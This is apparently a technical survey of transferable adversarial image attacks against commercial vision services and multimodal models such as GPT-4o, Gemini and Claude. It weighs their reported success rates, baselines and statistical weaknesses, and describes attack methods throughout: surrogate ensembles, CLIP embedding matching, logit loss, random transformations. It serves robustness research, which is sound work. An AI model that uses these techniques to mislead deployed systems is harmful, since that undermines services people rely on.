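Goodman also uploaded the unaltered photographs, which few of the other studies did. Amazon labelled 99 of the 100 cats correctly, Google and Clarifai 97 each, and Microsoft only 58. If the success rate covers all 100 photographs, an attack that changed nothing would have scored 42% on Microsoft.

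If the 42 photographs that failed before the attack also failed after it, a measured rate of 90% means that the attack changed about 83% of Microsoft's correct answers. On Amazon, the rate corrected for the baseline is still about 90%. The weak baseline therefore inflates the result on Microsoft but does not fully explain it.

Microsoft's low score on cats probably reflects the scoring rule more than its model, because the same service labelled 98 of 100 other animals correctly. Perhaps it often put a broader word such as "animal" first. If the other services also gave broader words for altered cats, those answers counted as successful attacks too. A test with a single class can't show how often this happens, or whether the attack works equally well on bridges and trucks.

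#### What the surrogate learned from the service

Goodman's attack also used answers from the services it targeted. Goodman froze the feature layers of ResNet-152, retrained only the last layer on the service's labels for a set of photographs, and then computed adversarial images from those photographs. The attack needs two queries per image, presumably one for the training label and one for the final test.

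Retraining the surrogate on the service's own labels avoids the label mismatch. It also makes the experiment a middle case between pure transfer and the work of Papernot and colleagues, who trained surrogates on a service's answers. The retraining probably gave the attack only a small advantage. The last layer of ResNet-152 receives 2,048 feature values, so it can fit the labels of a few hundred photographs almost perfectly without learning much about the service's decision boundaries. The feature term also does not use this layer. Goodman could have measured the advantage by retraining the last layer on different photographs.

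The size of the alterations is a bigger obstacle to comparing Goodman's rates with others. Goodman varied the step size from 1 to 8 and considered the image quality acceptable because the peak signal-to-noise ratio always stayed above 20 decibels. That limit corresponds to an RMSD of 25.5, well above the maximum possible under a budget of 16.

Goodman compared the attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the same series of gradient steps without the feature term. At every step size, the feature term raised the success rate. It also lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the images had changed more, although they stayed closer to the originals in structural similarity. Goodman did not compare the attacks at equal RMSD, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger changes.

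### Matching a target image on CLIP models

An attacker who only flattens an image's features, or pushes them away from their original values, can't choose which wrong answer the service gives. To choose it, the attacker has to move the features toward a target, and a picture can define that target as well as a label can.

CLIP is a family of public models that turn images and text into embeddings, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. The models are trained on captioned images so that an image and its caption receive similar embeddings. As a result, two images with similar content usually have similar embeddings, even if no class name covers that content. An attacker can therefore choose any target image, such as a photo of a child eating cake, and alter a different image until its embedding resembles the target's.

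Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used three CLIP models as surrogates, with different training data and different patch sizes. The attack maximises

(1/3) · Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(crop of x*), fⱼ(crop of t) )

Here t is the target image, fⱼ(·) is the embedding that surrogate j computes, and cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. In each of 300 steps, the attack takes a random crop covering between half and all of each image, resizes it to full size, and computes the gradient of the average cosine similarity. It then changes the pixel values by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the similarity, keeping each value within 16 of the original.

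Without the random crops, the altered image reached the highest similarity to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst to the commercial models. This is the overfitting problem again, since an image can match the target's overall embedding through quirks of the three surrogate networks. Random crops force the attack to put features of the target into many parts of the picture. Matching embeddings is not enough by itself. AttackVLM, an older method that matches whole images on a single CLIP model, succeeded on at most 2% of images on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

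#### Results by commercial model

The next table gives the results for 100 images, by the similarity rule with its lenient threshold of 0.3 and by keyword matching.

| Commercial model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | More than half of the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
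| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 78% | 59% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35% | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The success rate above 90% in the paper's title holds for the three OpenAI models at the threshold of 0.3. The attack failed about two times out of three on the Claude models. In a larger test with 1,000 images, success on Gemini 2.0 fell from 76% at a threshold of 0.3 to 44% at 0.5. The models that reason before answering were about as easy to mislead as the others. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models share their vision components with the ordinary versions and reason only about the resulting text.

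These rates are still much higher than the 18% on Clarifai in 2016, with much smaller changes to the images. But the two experiments measure different things, and a general resemblance between two descriptions is easier to achieve than a label close to one chosen class.

Lowering the budget from 16 to 8 reduced success by the similarity rule only from 95% to 82% on GPT-4o, but from 78% to 46% on Gemini 2.0 and from 29% to 5% on Claude 3.5. At a budget of 4, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%, respectively.

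The choice of surrogates affected the target models just as unevenly. With the standard step size, the three CLIP models together achieved 26% on Claude 3.5. Removing ViT-B/32, which has the coarsest patches of the three, lowered that rate to 3% but barely changed the rate on GPT-4o (from 95% to 91%). The rate on GPT-4o fell most, to 66%, when the model with the finest patches was removed. An attacker who cannot test an image in advance doesn't know which surrogate will matter, so combining several is safer.

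The 29% for Claude 3.5 in the table comes from a smaller step size, which Li, Zhao and colleagues chose because it worked better on Claude. An attacker without feedback could not have known this, so the 26% is the fairer estimate of pure transfer.

#### Why Claude resisted, and for how long

Li, Zhao and colleagues suspect that Claude relies more on the overall structure of a picture and less on fine detail, which would fit the finding that attacks on Claude depend on the coarsest surrogate. Claude's image encoder may also resemble CLIP less than its competitors' encoders do. Nobody outside Anthropic can check either explanation.

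A model that resists the target image can still misread the original. *SGHA-Attack (2026)* repeated the 2025 attack on Claude 3.5 under a different scoring rule. Claude described the attacker's intended content for only 7% of the images, but the attack misled it in some way on 52%.

The pattern persisted in later models. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran the 2025 attack on newer models in 2026, it succeeded on 96% of images on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their own attack succeeded on 64% of images on the same Claude model, and they made those images without querying it. They cover parts of a photograph, use the public vision-language model Qwen3-VL to describe what remains, and concentrate the alteration on the regions that most affect the descriptions. They also use eight surrogates instead of three.

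The 64% again depends on the lenient threshold, and only 24% of the images matched at least two of the three keywords. Still, the much lower rate in 2025 seems to have been due to the attack as much as the model. In a variant that took the descriptions from Claude itself, removing this guidance cut success from 70% to 19%, so the choice of regions accounted for most of the improvement there.

Embedding attacks have kept improving against newer systems. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs (2026)* tested 1,000 image pairs on each of five models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6. Its attack succeeded on 66.7% of the pairs on average, 21.5 percentage points more than the strongest earlier method it tested. The gain was about 30 points on each GPT-5.6 model, but only 7 on Claude Opus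 5 and 10 on Gemini.

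## Success rates measured on commercial platforms

Mao and colleagues ran the largest test of transfer on labelling services, sending 36,000 images to Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They altered the same 200 photographs, 20 from each of ten ImageNet classes, in 180 settings that combined various surrogates with nine attacks. In a second test, they used 200 photographs of faces, half of men and half of women, and asked Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba for the person's gender, which Google's service did not report.

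In 162 of the settings, the surrogate was a ResNet. These settings cover every combination of three depths, three kinds of training data, nine attacks, and a start either from scratch or from a network pretrained on all of ImageNet. The averages for object photographs come from these settings:

| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
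| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

An attacker who picked a setting at random could expect these rates. They are low even though the perturbation budget was large, at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 out of 255. Mao and colleagues could see mild noise in the images at this level and call the experiment a stress test. But the nine attacks were basic, with no momentum, ensemble or random image transformations, and the surrogates had learned only ten classes.

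Oddly, Alibaba's matching rate of 9.7% exceeds its misclassification rate. At least 3% of the images must have received a label for the surrogate's wrong class while keeping one for the original class. Alibaba could have returned the wrong-class label before the attack too, so the matching rate may overstate what the attacks achieved.

In the gender test, Amazon misclassified 3% of the altered photographs of women and 4% of those of men. The rates were 7% for women and 12% for men on Baidu, and 8% and 5% on Alibaba.

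### What made an attack transfer

Mao and colleagues used linear regression to work out which of the attacker's choices mattered. The data are 648 rates, one for each setting on each service. The regression describes each rate as a starting value for the service plus a fixed number of percentage points for each choice. On Google, the starting value for misclassification is 23.5%, the estimate for a ResNet surrogate trained from scratch on ordinary photographs and attacked with UAP, a method that builds one pattern for many images. Switching to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds 7.3 points and pretraining the surrogate subtracts 1.8, so the estimate with both changes is 29.0%. Because every combination occurs on every service, the 7.3 points are the difference between the average rates of FGSM and UAP.

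The service alone accounts for about 65% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding the surrogate's pretraining and training data raises this to 66%, and adding the attack raises it to 90%. The choice of attack therefore matters most among the factors an attacker controls, since the attacker cannot choose how robust the service is. The table gives each attack's effect relative to UAP, in percentage points.

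| Attack | How it works | Misclassification | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step away from the true label | +7.3 | +2.1 |
| Step-LLC | One step towards the least likely label | +7.8 | −1.0 |
| RFGSM | A random change, then one gradient step | 0.0 | +2.4 |
| PGD | Ten steps away from the true label | +0.3 | +2.0 |
| LLC | Several steps towards the least likely label | +0.2 | −2.8 |
| DeepFool | The smallest change that gives a wrong label | −5.0 | +1.5 |
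| BLB | A small change that gives a chosen label | −4.8 | −2.5 |
| CW2 | A small change that gives a chosen label | −4.7 | −2.6 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that one-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones. FGSM clearly beat PGD at causing misclassification, and Step-LLC clearly beat LLC. But FGSM and PGD had almost the same matching rate, and RFGSM, which also takes only one gradient step, misled the services no more often than PGD.

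The size of the changes may explain the pattern better than the number of steps. FGSM moves almost every pixel value by the full budget, so its RMSD is close to the maximum. In an iterative attack, later steps can partly undo earlier ones, and DeepFool, BLB and CW2 are designed to keep the change small. Mao and colleagues found a correlation above 0.8 between the misclassification rate and the L2 norm of the change, which is proportional to the RMSD for images of equal size. The correlation with the largest change to any pixel value was at most 0.41, and it disappeared once they controlled for the L2 norm. Random changes that used the full budget also misled the services more often than many of the attacks.

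This would resolve an apparent conflict with Liu and colleagues, who found that iterative ensemble images transferred much better than one-step ensemble images at a similar RMSD of about 17. An attacker who can use the whole budget with either method may do well with one step, but more steps seem to help for a given amount of visible change.

#### Surrogate depth, pretraining and architecture

Depth had no measurable effect among the 18-, 34- and 50-layer ResNets in the object test, but the 18-layer version did best in the gender test. Mao and colleagues also tested four VGG networks on objects. VGG-16 raised the misclassification rate by 7.8 points over VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 made no difference. They infer that a medium depth is best. The evidence is thin, because each depth seems to have been represented by a single trained network. The statistical test treats the results of nine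 attacks on four services as separate evidence, but a quirk of one network would affect them all.

The VGG results show that a well-chosen attack setting can succeed much more often than the average. For FGSM on VGG-16, the regression estimates a misclassification rate of 45% on Google and 29% on Amazon, compared with averages of 23% and 7% across all the ResNet settings.

For objects, pretraining lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. Mao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that misclassification depends on where the surrogate's decision boundaries lie, while matching depends more on the direction towards another class, which a better-trained network should capture more accurately. In the gender test, where the two rates are the same, pretraining raised both by one to two points.

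No surrogate architecture was best for every attack. An earlier laboratory study had found that adversarial images made on VGG networks transferred widely, while images made on other networks mostly transferred only within the same architecture family. On the commercial services, images made on ResNet and Inception surrogates also transferred.

Photographs that the surrogate misclassified before the attack had higher transfer rates than the rest, and Mao and colleagues recommend that attackers use them. The service might have misclassified some of these photographs even without any alteration.

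The study also tested whether adversarial images transfer better when the attack continues past the decision boundary until the wrong label leads by a wide margin. A larger lead in probability was associated with more transfer, but a larger lead in logits, which the CW2 attack lets its user set, did not reliably help.

#### Limits and the contrast with the Clarifai test

Mao and colleagues warn readers not to rank the services. They also note that regression finds correlations and treats effects as additive, which they may not be. The attacks used fixed parameters, including a margin of zero for CW2, which an attacker would probably increase.

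Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted images "almost never" transfer concerned images made on a single surrogate. Mao and colleagues present their positive matching rates as a departure from that finding, though they mention in their review of earlier work that Liu and colleagues introduced the ensemble method to overcome the problem. The ensemble method reached 18% on Clarifai. Liu and colleagues' single-surrogate rate there was 2%, with a confidence interval up to 7% that includes Mao and colleagues' averages for Amazon and Baidu.

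The contrast narrows further when only BLB and CW2, the two attacks that aim at a chosen label, are counted. Averaged over the ResNet surrogates, their matching rate in the regression is about 7% on Google and Alibaba, but 1% on Amazon and less than 1% on Baidu, so "almost never" is still a fair description for the last two.

### Targeted attacks on Google

Better attacks later raised the targeted rates well above these levels. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that researchers had stopped their attacks too early and used the wrong loss. The usual cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the surrogate's probability for the target label. Its gradient with respect to the target's logit is

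p − 1

which shrinks towards 0 as p approaches 1. Once the surrogate is confident, the attack therefore has little reason to strengthen the target further, even though another model may still not recognise it. Zhao, Liu and Larson used the negative logit itself as the loss. Its gradient is always −1, so the image can keep improving.

The attack also resized and padded the image at random before each gradient computation so that it would not rely on exact pixel positions. With 300 steps on ResNet-50, the logit loss produced the target label on DenseNet-121 for 72.5% of images, compared with 42.6% for cross-entropy. With only 20 steps, the rates were 29% and 27%. The gain did not extend to Inception-v3, which gave the target label for only 9% of the images.

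Zhao, Liu and Larson tested Google's service with adversarial versions of 100 photographs that it had labelled correctly. They made these images by attacking four networks of different design together, with a perturbation budget of 16. The target label appeared in Google's list for 18% of the images made with the logit loss and 7% of those made with the cross-entropy loss. With either loss, the correct label disappeared from the list for 51% of images.

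That 18% matches the Clarifai result by coincidence. The changes to the images were much smaller this time, with an RMSD of at most 16, compared with about 31.

Later attacks on Google put more emphasis on random transformations. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* introduced one such attack, S4ST, which Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) revised in *S4ST*. It randomly enlarges and shrinks the picture during the attack, divides it into six blocks, scales each block separately, and adds other changes such as flips. The paper argues that nearly all vision models learn to recognise things at many sizes because they train on randomly cropped and resized photographs. A target that survives rescaling on the surrogate should therefore also survive on other models.

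An experiment by Liu, Peng and colleagues supports this. They compared ResNet-50 networks trained with and without such cropping. The network trained without it was harder to mislead with transferred images, but its ImageNet accuracy was 69% instead of 76%.

The next table covers targeted tests on Google. Each test counted as a success if the target or an accepted synonym appeared anywhere in the returned list. A dash means that the budget does not appear beside the Google result.

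| Attack | Surrogate | Photographs | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss, Zhao, Liu and Larson | Four networks | 100, labelled correctly at first | 16 | 18% |
| Diversified weight pruning | Four networks | 100, labelled correctly at first | – | 50% |
| Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) | ResNet-50 | 500, chosen at random | – | 68% |
| M3D | ResNet-50 | 100 for each of five targets | 16 | 23% to 61%, average 38% |
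| S4ST, first version | ResNet-50 | 100 for each of five targets | 16 | 42% to 70%, average 57% |
| S4ST, first version | Four networks | 100 for each of five targets | 16 | 54% to 88%, average 70% |
| S4ST, revised | ResNet-50 | 100 for each of five targets, three of them the same | 16 | Average 55% |
| S4ST, revised | Ensemble | 100 for each of five targets, three of them the same | 16 | Average 86% |

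The rise from 18% to 86% is partly due to better attacks. Liu, Peng and colleagues used 1,000 images and a ResNet-50 surrogate to compare attacks on 14 public networks that do not change. Without transformations, the networks gave the target label for 0.8% of images on average. This rose to 22% with random resizing and padding, and to 83% with S4ST. These attacks all altered the images by nearly the same amount, so larger alterations cannot explain the improvement.

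The rows do not form a ranking, and the most reliable comparisons are within a single test, such as RAP's 342 successes against its baseline's 232. The baselines in the RAP and weight-pruning tests both combined older methods, but RAP's succeeded on 46% of 500 images with one surrogate, while the other reached only 27% with four. In both tests, people decided which synonyms to accept. The tests also used photographs chosen in different ways and ran at different times. Any of these factors could account for much of the gap.

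Google also seems harder to attack than the usual test networks. *Everywhere Attack*, which made its images on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and improved on its baselines, describes Google as much more difficult than the models it had tested before. S4ST's success rate was 55% on Google, where the target only had to be one of about ten labels, and 83% on the public networks, where it had to be the top label.

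#### The same images on three services

The revised S4ST test also covered Microsoft Azure and Baidu, with 500 images per attack on each service. SASD-WS, an older attack, first retrains its surrogate model on 1.2 million photographs.

| Attack | Google | Azure | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASD-WS, ResNet-50 | 51% | 65% | 89% |
| S4ST, ResNet-50 | 55% | 67% | 87% |
| S4ST, ensemble | 86% | 93% | 96% |

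Targeted attacks succeeded most often on Baidu in this test, but Baidu had the lowest matching rate in Mao and colleagues' experiment. The services differ even more on individual targets. For "street sign", SASD-WS succeeded on 2% of images on Google, 39% on Azure and 79% on Baidu. These differences may come from the services' label sets as much as from their robustness. According to *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), Baidu's service recognises over 100,000 categories, so it is more likely to have a label for the attacker's target.

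Liu, Peng and colleagues also sent the unaltered photographs to Baidu and found none of the targets in its answers. This rules out chance matches on the clean photographs for Baidu, but not for Google, where the accepted labels were different. For "hippopotamus", the only accepted label on Baidu was the animal's name, while the Google list includes "snout", which would suit a photograph of a dog or a horse. For "goose", the Google list includes "ducks".

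The tests of vision-language models used multiple-choice questions instead of synonym lists. The prompt asked the model to describe the picture and then choose the best match from six labels: the original, the target and four random ones. With ensemble images, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the target for 70% of images on average. Getting a model to choose the target from a list is easier than getting it to name the target unprompted, but the answers can be scored without judging whether two labels mean the same thing. Without an attack, the public model Qwen3-VL 8B never chose the target and chose the original 99% of the time.

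### Non-targeted attacks

Non-targeted success rates are mostly higher, but definitions of success vary even more between papers. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) introduced FPR, an attack that uses a vision transformer (ViT-B) as its surrogate, and tested it on Baidu and Alibaba.

| Attack | Service | Surrogate | Photographs | What counted as success | Rate |
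|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss, Zhao, Liu and Larson | Google | Four networks | 100, labelled correctly at first | No correct label left in the list | 51% |
| *StyLess* | Google | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | Top label changed | 85% |
| Surrogate ensemble search | Google | Ensemble, adjusted between queries | 100, labelled correctly at first | Top label changed | 91% |
| FPR | Baidu | ViT-B | 50, labelled correctly at first | Wrong classification | 86% |
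| FPR | Alibaba | ViT-B | 50, labelled correctly at first | Wrong classification | 80% |

The 51% and 85% success rates on Google come from tests with different criteria. The 85% test required a different label in first place, while the 51% test required every acceptable label to disappear from a list of up to ten. The images in the 51% test were also aimed at a target, so the loss of acceptable labels was a side effect.

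Surrogate ensemble search uses Google's answers to improve each image, so it is not pure transfer. It needed an average of 2.9 queries per image. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used no surrogate and succeeded on 70% of images after 5,000 queries. Surrogates probably save a great many queries, but the two query counts are not directly comparable, because the 2019 attack had to remove all of Google's original top three labels, while the ensemble search only had to change the first.

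A similar mixture of methods produced one of the highest success rates on Baidu. *DP-TRAE* (2025) computes changes on a surrogate, then refines them with a limited number of queries. With this method, Baidu's top three categories were wrong for 92% of 50 images. Many of the images succeeded before the queries ran out, which suggests that transfer contributed much of the success, but the 92% combines both stages.

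*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) tested a method that selects surrogates from a larger pool and found that it beat an ordinary ensemble on Google and Baidu. The paper also tested vision-language models by asking for a one-word label and counting any change in the word as a success.

### Correcting for errors on unaltered photographs

Some papers report the service's accuracy under attack and leave the reader to subtract it from 100%. This can greatly exaggerate an attack, as the results of Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, make clear. They tested several attacks on four Chinese services and also published the accuracy on unaltered photographs:

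| Service | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 81.3% |
| Huawei | 64.3% |
| Baidu | 48.5% |
| Tencent | 47.0% |

One of the attacks lowered Tencent's accuracy by 22.3 points, from 47% on the unmodified photographs to 24.7%. Subtracting 24.7% from 100% would overstate the attack's success rate at about 75%, since the same calculation gives 53% for the unmodified photographs.

The share of correct answers that the attack destroyed is a more useful figure. If a₀ is the accuracy before the attack and a₁ the accuracy after it, this share is at least

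(a₀ − a₁) / a₀

For Tencent, this gives 22.3 / 47.0, or about 47%. The true share could be higher, because Tencent may have labeled some photographs correctly only after the attack, and each of these would offset one lost answer. If Alibaba's accuracy had also fallen to 24.7%, its share would have been at least 70%, so two services with the same accuracy under attack can have lost very different shares of their correct answers.

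The scoring rule may partly explain the low starting values for Tencent and Baidu, as with Microsoft's score on Goodman's cats. These values therefore do not prove that the two services recognise pictures badly.

Another solution is to test only photographs that the service labels correctly before the attack, as the FPR test did. Its 86% success rate on Baidu therefore means that the attack made 86% of the correct answers wrong. If the same attack ran on photographs with the 48.5% starting accuracy that Niu and colleagues measured, and the wrong answers stayed wrong, accuracy would fall to about 7%. Counting every wrong answer as a success would then give the attack a 93% success rate. Testing only correctly labelled photographs probably favours clear ones, though, as in the Clarifai test.

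Niu and colleagues did not need the inflated figure to compare their attack with others. Accuracies on the same photographs show which attack does more damage, because the errors on the unaltered photographs are the same for every attack. Their method extends the momentum attack. Before each step, it averages the gradients at several random points near the current image, choosing each new point in the direction that the previous gradient indicated. This is meant to find changes that still work when the model differs slightly from the surrogate.

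### Small samples and favourable choices

Many of these tests used only 50 or 100 photographs, probably because a person had to read the services' answers. FPR misled Baidu on 43 of 50 photographs, or 86%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 93%. The next-best attack misled Baidu on 39 of the same photographs. Even if FPR succeeded on all 39 of these and on four more, two equally effective attacks would produce a split that uneven by chance one time in eight. On Alibaba, FPR's lead of 80% to 78% is a difference of one photograph.

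*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* tested its attack on Baidu with 60 photographs and an Inception-v3 surrogate. It reports a lead over other attacks of at least five percentage points, or three photographs, whether success meant removing the correct label from first place or from the top five. The lead of 85.2% to 75.6% in the *StyLess* test is much more reliable because that test used 1,000 photographs, which makes the difference 96 photographs.

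The choice of target labels can matter as much as the number of photographs. Zhao, Liu and Larson varied how highly a public classifier ranked the target label for the original picture. On public networks, the logit attack succeeded on 84% of images when the target was the second most likely label and 53% when it was the least likely of all 1,000. The cross-entropy attack's success rate fell from 90% to 25%, so which attack did better depended on the target.

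The perturbation budget can also change which attack does better. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the older attack TTP produced the target label on DenseNet-121 slightly more often than the logit attack (80% to 76%). With a budget of 8, the logit attack succeeded more often (45% to 38%).

Five targets are also too few to represent ImageNet's 1,000 classes. M3D's rates on Google range from 23% for "parachute" to 61% for "bulldog", so a different selection could have changed the average by ten points or more. The revised S4ST test replaced "grey owl" and "bulldog" with "hippopotamus" and "cannon". That removed the problem of accepting "dog" for any breed, but the averages of the two versions, 57% and 55% with one surrogate, therefore cover different sets of targets.

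Nearly all of these results come from people testing attacks they designed themselves, who know how to tune their own method and have less reason to tune a competitor's. Liu, Peng and colleagues also point out that many attacks described as needing no access to the target had parameters chosen by trying them on the test networks. For their own attack, S4ST, they chose the parameters using only the surrogate model. Some older attacks were also trained on the same dataset as the networks they were tested on, an advantage that would be smaller against a commercial service with different training data.

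### Repeated tests on newer services

Most papers do not give the dates on which images were uploaded, although the services can change at any time. Mao and colleagues cite Amazon's statement that its service continues to learn from new data. Repeating the same attack is the only way to check whether an old success rate still holds.

M3D offers the best such repeat. Zhao, Chu and colleagues tested it on Google in 2022, and *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* tested it again in 2024 with the same five targets:

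| Target | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey owl | 24% | 23% |
| Goose | 37% | 39% |
| Bulldog | 61% | 46% |
| Parachute | 23% | 28% |
| Street sign | 47% | 39% |
| Average | 38% | 35% |

Chance could easily explain the difference between the averages. Only the result for "bulldog" changed much, and it has the loosest synonym list. If Google updated its model between the tests, the update did not noticeably protect it against this attack. A competing group ran the repeat test, so the 2022 result probably did not depend on favourable handling by M3D's designers.

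*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) repeated the logit attack more loosely, comparing its own method with what appears to be the same attack and using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. The older attack reached 19.4% on Google, close to the 18% from 2020, and the new method reached 48.6%. Using one surrogate instead of four should have made the attack weaker, so the similar rates do not show that Google's model stayed equally vulnerable. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) also used the logit attack as a comparison, following the same procedure with 100 randomly chosen photographs.

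Repeat tests are now more common on vision-language models than on labelling services, because new papers run older attacks on the latest models. For example, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* tested two earlier attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna. The stronger one succeeded on 25.0% of images, and the paper's own attack on 55.7%. Among labelling services, a repeat of Mao and colleagues' object test would be especially useful, since they published their code and results. The 36,000 uploads would cost about $54 at Google's 2019 price.

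## Comparison with random noise and ordinary image edits

A misclassification rate counts every changed answer, including those that any disturbance of the same size would have caused. To measure the effect of the specific pattern that the attack computed, researchers also need to upload the same photographs with random changes of equal size as controls. Very few researchers have done this on a commercial service.

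### Random changes at full strength

Mao and colleagues had found a correlation above 0.8 between the misclassification rate and the L2 norm of the change. To test whether the size of the change alone was enough to cause misclassification, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by exactly 0.1, the full budget. This produces the largest RMSD the budget allows, about 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

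The fast gradient sign method is the fairest comparison because it also changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget. Its rates in this table are estimates from the paper's regressions.

| Service | Random changes | Fast gradient sign, ResNet surrogates | Fast gradient sign, VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | 30% | 45% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | 26% | 42% |
| Alibaba | 25.4% | 14% | 30% |
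| Amazon | 16.5% | 14% | 29% |

Random changes misled all four services more often than gradient images made on ResNets, and far more often than the average attack in the study. Only the gradient images made on VGG-16 misled the services more often than random changes did, by 5 to 12 percentage points. These VGG-16 images misled Google on 45% of photographs and Amazon on 29%. If every photograph that fails with random changes also fails under the attack, the VGG-16 images misled Google on only about 10% of the remaining photographs and Amazon on about 15%.

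However, the random images were an imperfect control, because for each photograph Mao and colleagues kept drawing new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. This selection uses the surrogate but helps the attacker very little. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so the cosine between a random pattern and the surrogate's gradient is typically about 0.001 in size. The best of 1,000 draws would reach only about 0.004, while the pattern from the fast gradient sign method would reach about 0.8 if the gradient's values followed a bell curve.

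The selection of photographs could matter more. Random changes most easily fool a surrogate on photographs it barely classified correctly, and those photographs may also be hard for the services to classify. If the rates cover only photographs on which a random change fooled the surrogate, they are probably higher than they would be with a single random change to every photograph.

Still, the results fit the laboratory measurements of Liu and colleagues. Gaussian noise with an RMSD of 23.6 to 28.0 misled their five public networks on 14% to 45% of images, and noise with an RMSD of 25.5 misled the four services at rates within that range. The comparison is rough because the two studies scored answers differently, but it suggests that the services were about as sensitive to noise as ordinary ImageNet networks.

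Misclassification followed the L2 norm rather than the largest change to any value, so a control has to match both the RMSD and the perturbation budget.

### Visible noise on labelling services

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) added impulse noise to images without using a surrogate model. Impulse noise replaces a random share of the pixel values with 0 or 255. They tested the images on Google's demonstration website on 7 April 2017, starting with 5% of the values and adding 5 points at a time until none of Google's labels was relevant to the original picture. For 100 ImageNet photographs this took 14.25% on average, and 35% was enough for all of them. Google labeled a noisy teapot "Biology" and a noisy airplane "Bird". Defeating Google's face detector took more noise, an average of 23.8% over 40 portraits.

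People could still recognise the pictures, but nobody would have missed the noise. Replacing a value with 0 or 255 at random changes it by at least 127.5 in the root-mean-square sense, so the RMSD at noise density p is at least

127.5 · √p

At 14.25% noise, the RMSD is at least 48, about three times the maximum under a budget of 16. Even the starting level of 5% gives at least 28.5. The experiment shows that Google's service was fragile under heavy noise, but we can't infer from it how many adversarial images with an RMSD below 16 would have failed anyway.

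Other papers have overstated the result. *Requirements of API Documentation* (2020) reports that Google's labelling fails with "as little as 10% noise". That was enough for some of the printed examples, but the average amount needed was higher.

A later test found much greater sensitivity. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) applied four ordinary edits to 100 photographs of cats: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, rotation, and removing colour channels or converting to greyscale. An edit counted as successful if the service's top label was no longer "cat". Goodman and Wei also tested image fusion, which blends the photograph with a second picture.

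| Service | Unaltered cats labelled correctly | Success of ordinary edits | Success of image fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Google | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97% | 98% | 98% |

These rates are for the most effective edits and settings, so a typical edit had a lower rate. Microsoft's 100% also includes the 42 photographs that had failed without any edit. Even so, both kinds of noise reached nearly 100% on every service except Amazon, and the impulse noise affected at most 4% of the values. Hosseini and colleagues had needed more than three times as much impulse noise on Google.

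Much of this difference probably comes from the stricter definition of success that Hosseini and colleagues used. They required every label to be unrelated to the picture, while Goodman and Wei counted even a change from "cat" to "mammal". The cat photographs were also only 224 pixels wide. If the earlier images were larger and Google shrank them, that would have averaged away part of the noise. Google may also have changed its model between the two studies.

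Visibility varied with the edit. Impulse noise at 4% leaves scattered dots on an easily recognisable cat. Its RMSD is at least 25.5, about the same as that of the random changes made by Mao and colleagues. Fusion can hide the original picture almost completely, although Goodman and Wei could still make out a cat that contributed only a fifth of the blend. RMSD is a limited measure of visibility, because rotation changes nearly every pixel value without hiding anything. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) found that rotation alone changed Google's labels, and that preprocessing the rotated pictures mostly restored the original labels.

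#### A belated control for the feature attack

Goodman later tested the feature attack on the same four services with 100 cat photographs and reported a success rate of about 90%. The results for the unaltered photographs are identical to those in the earlier cat test, so both tests probably used the same pictures. In the earlier test, ordinary edits had success rates of 98% or more on Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, so the 90% is no evidence that the computed pattern mattered on these three services.

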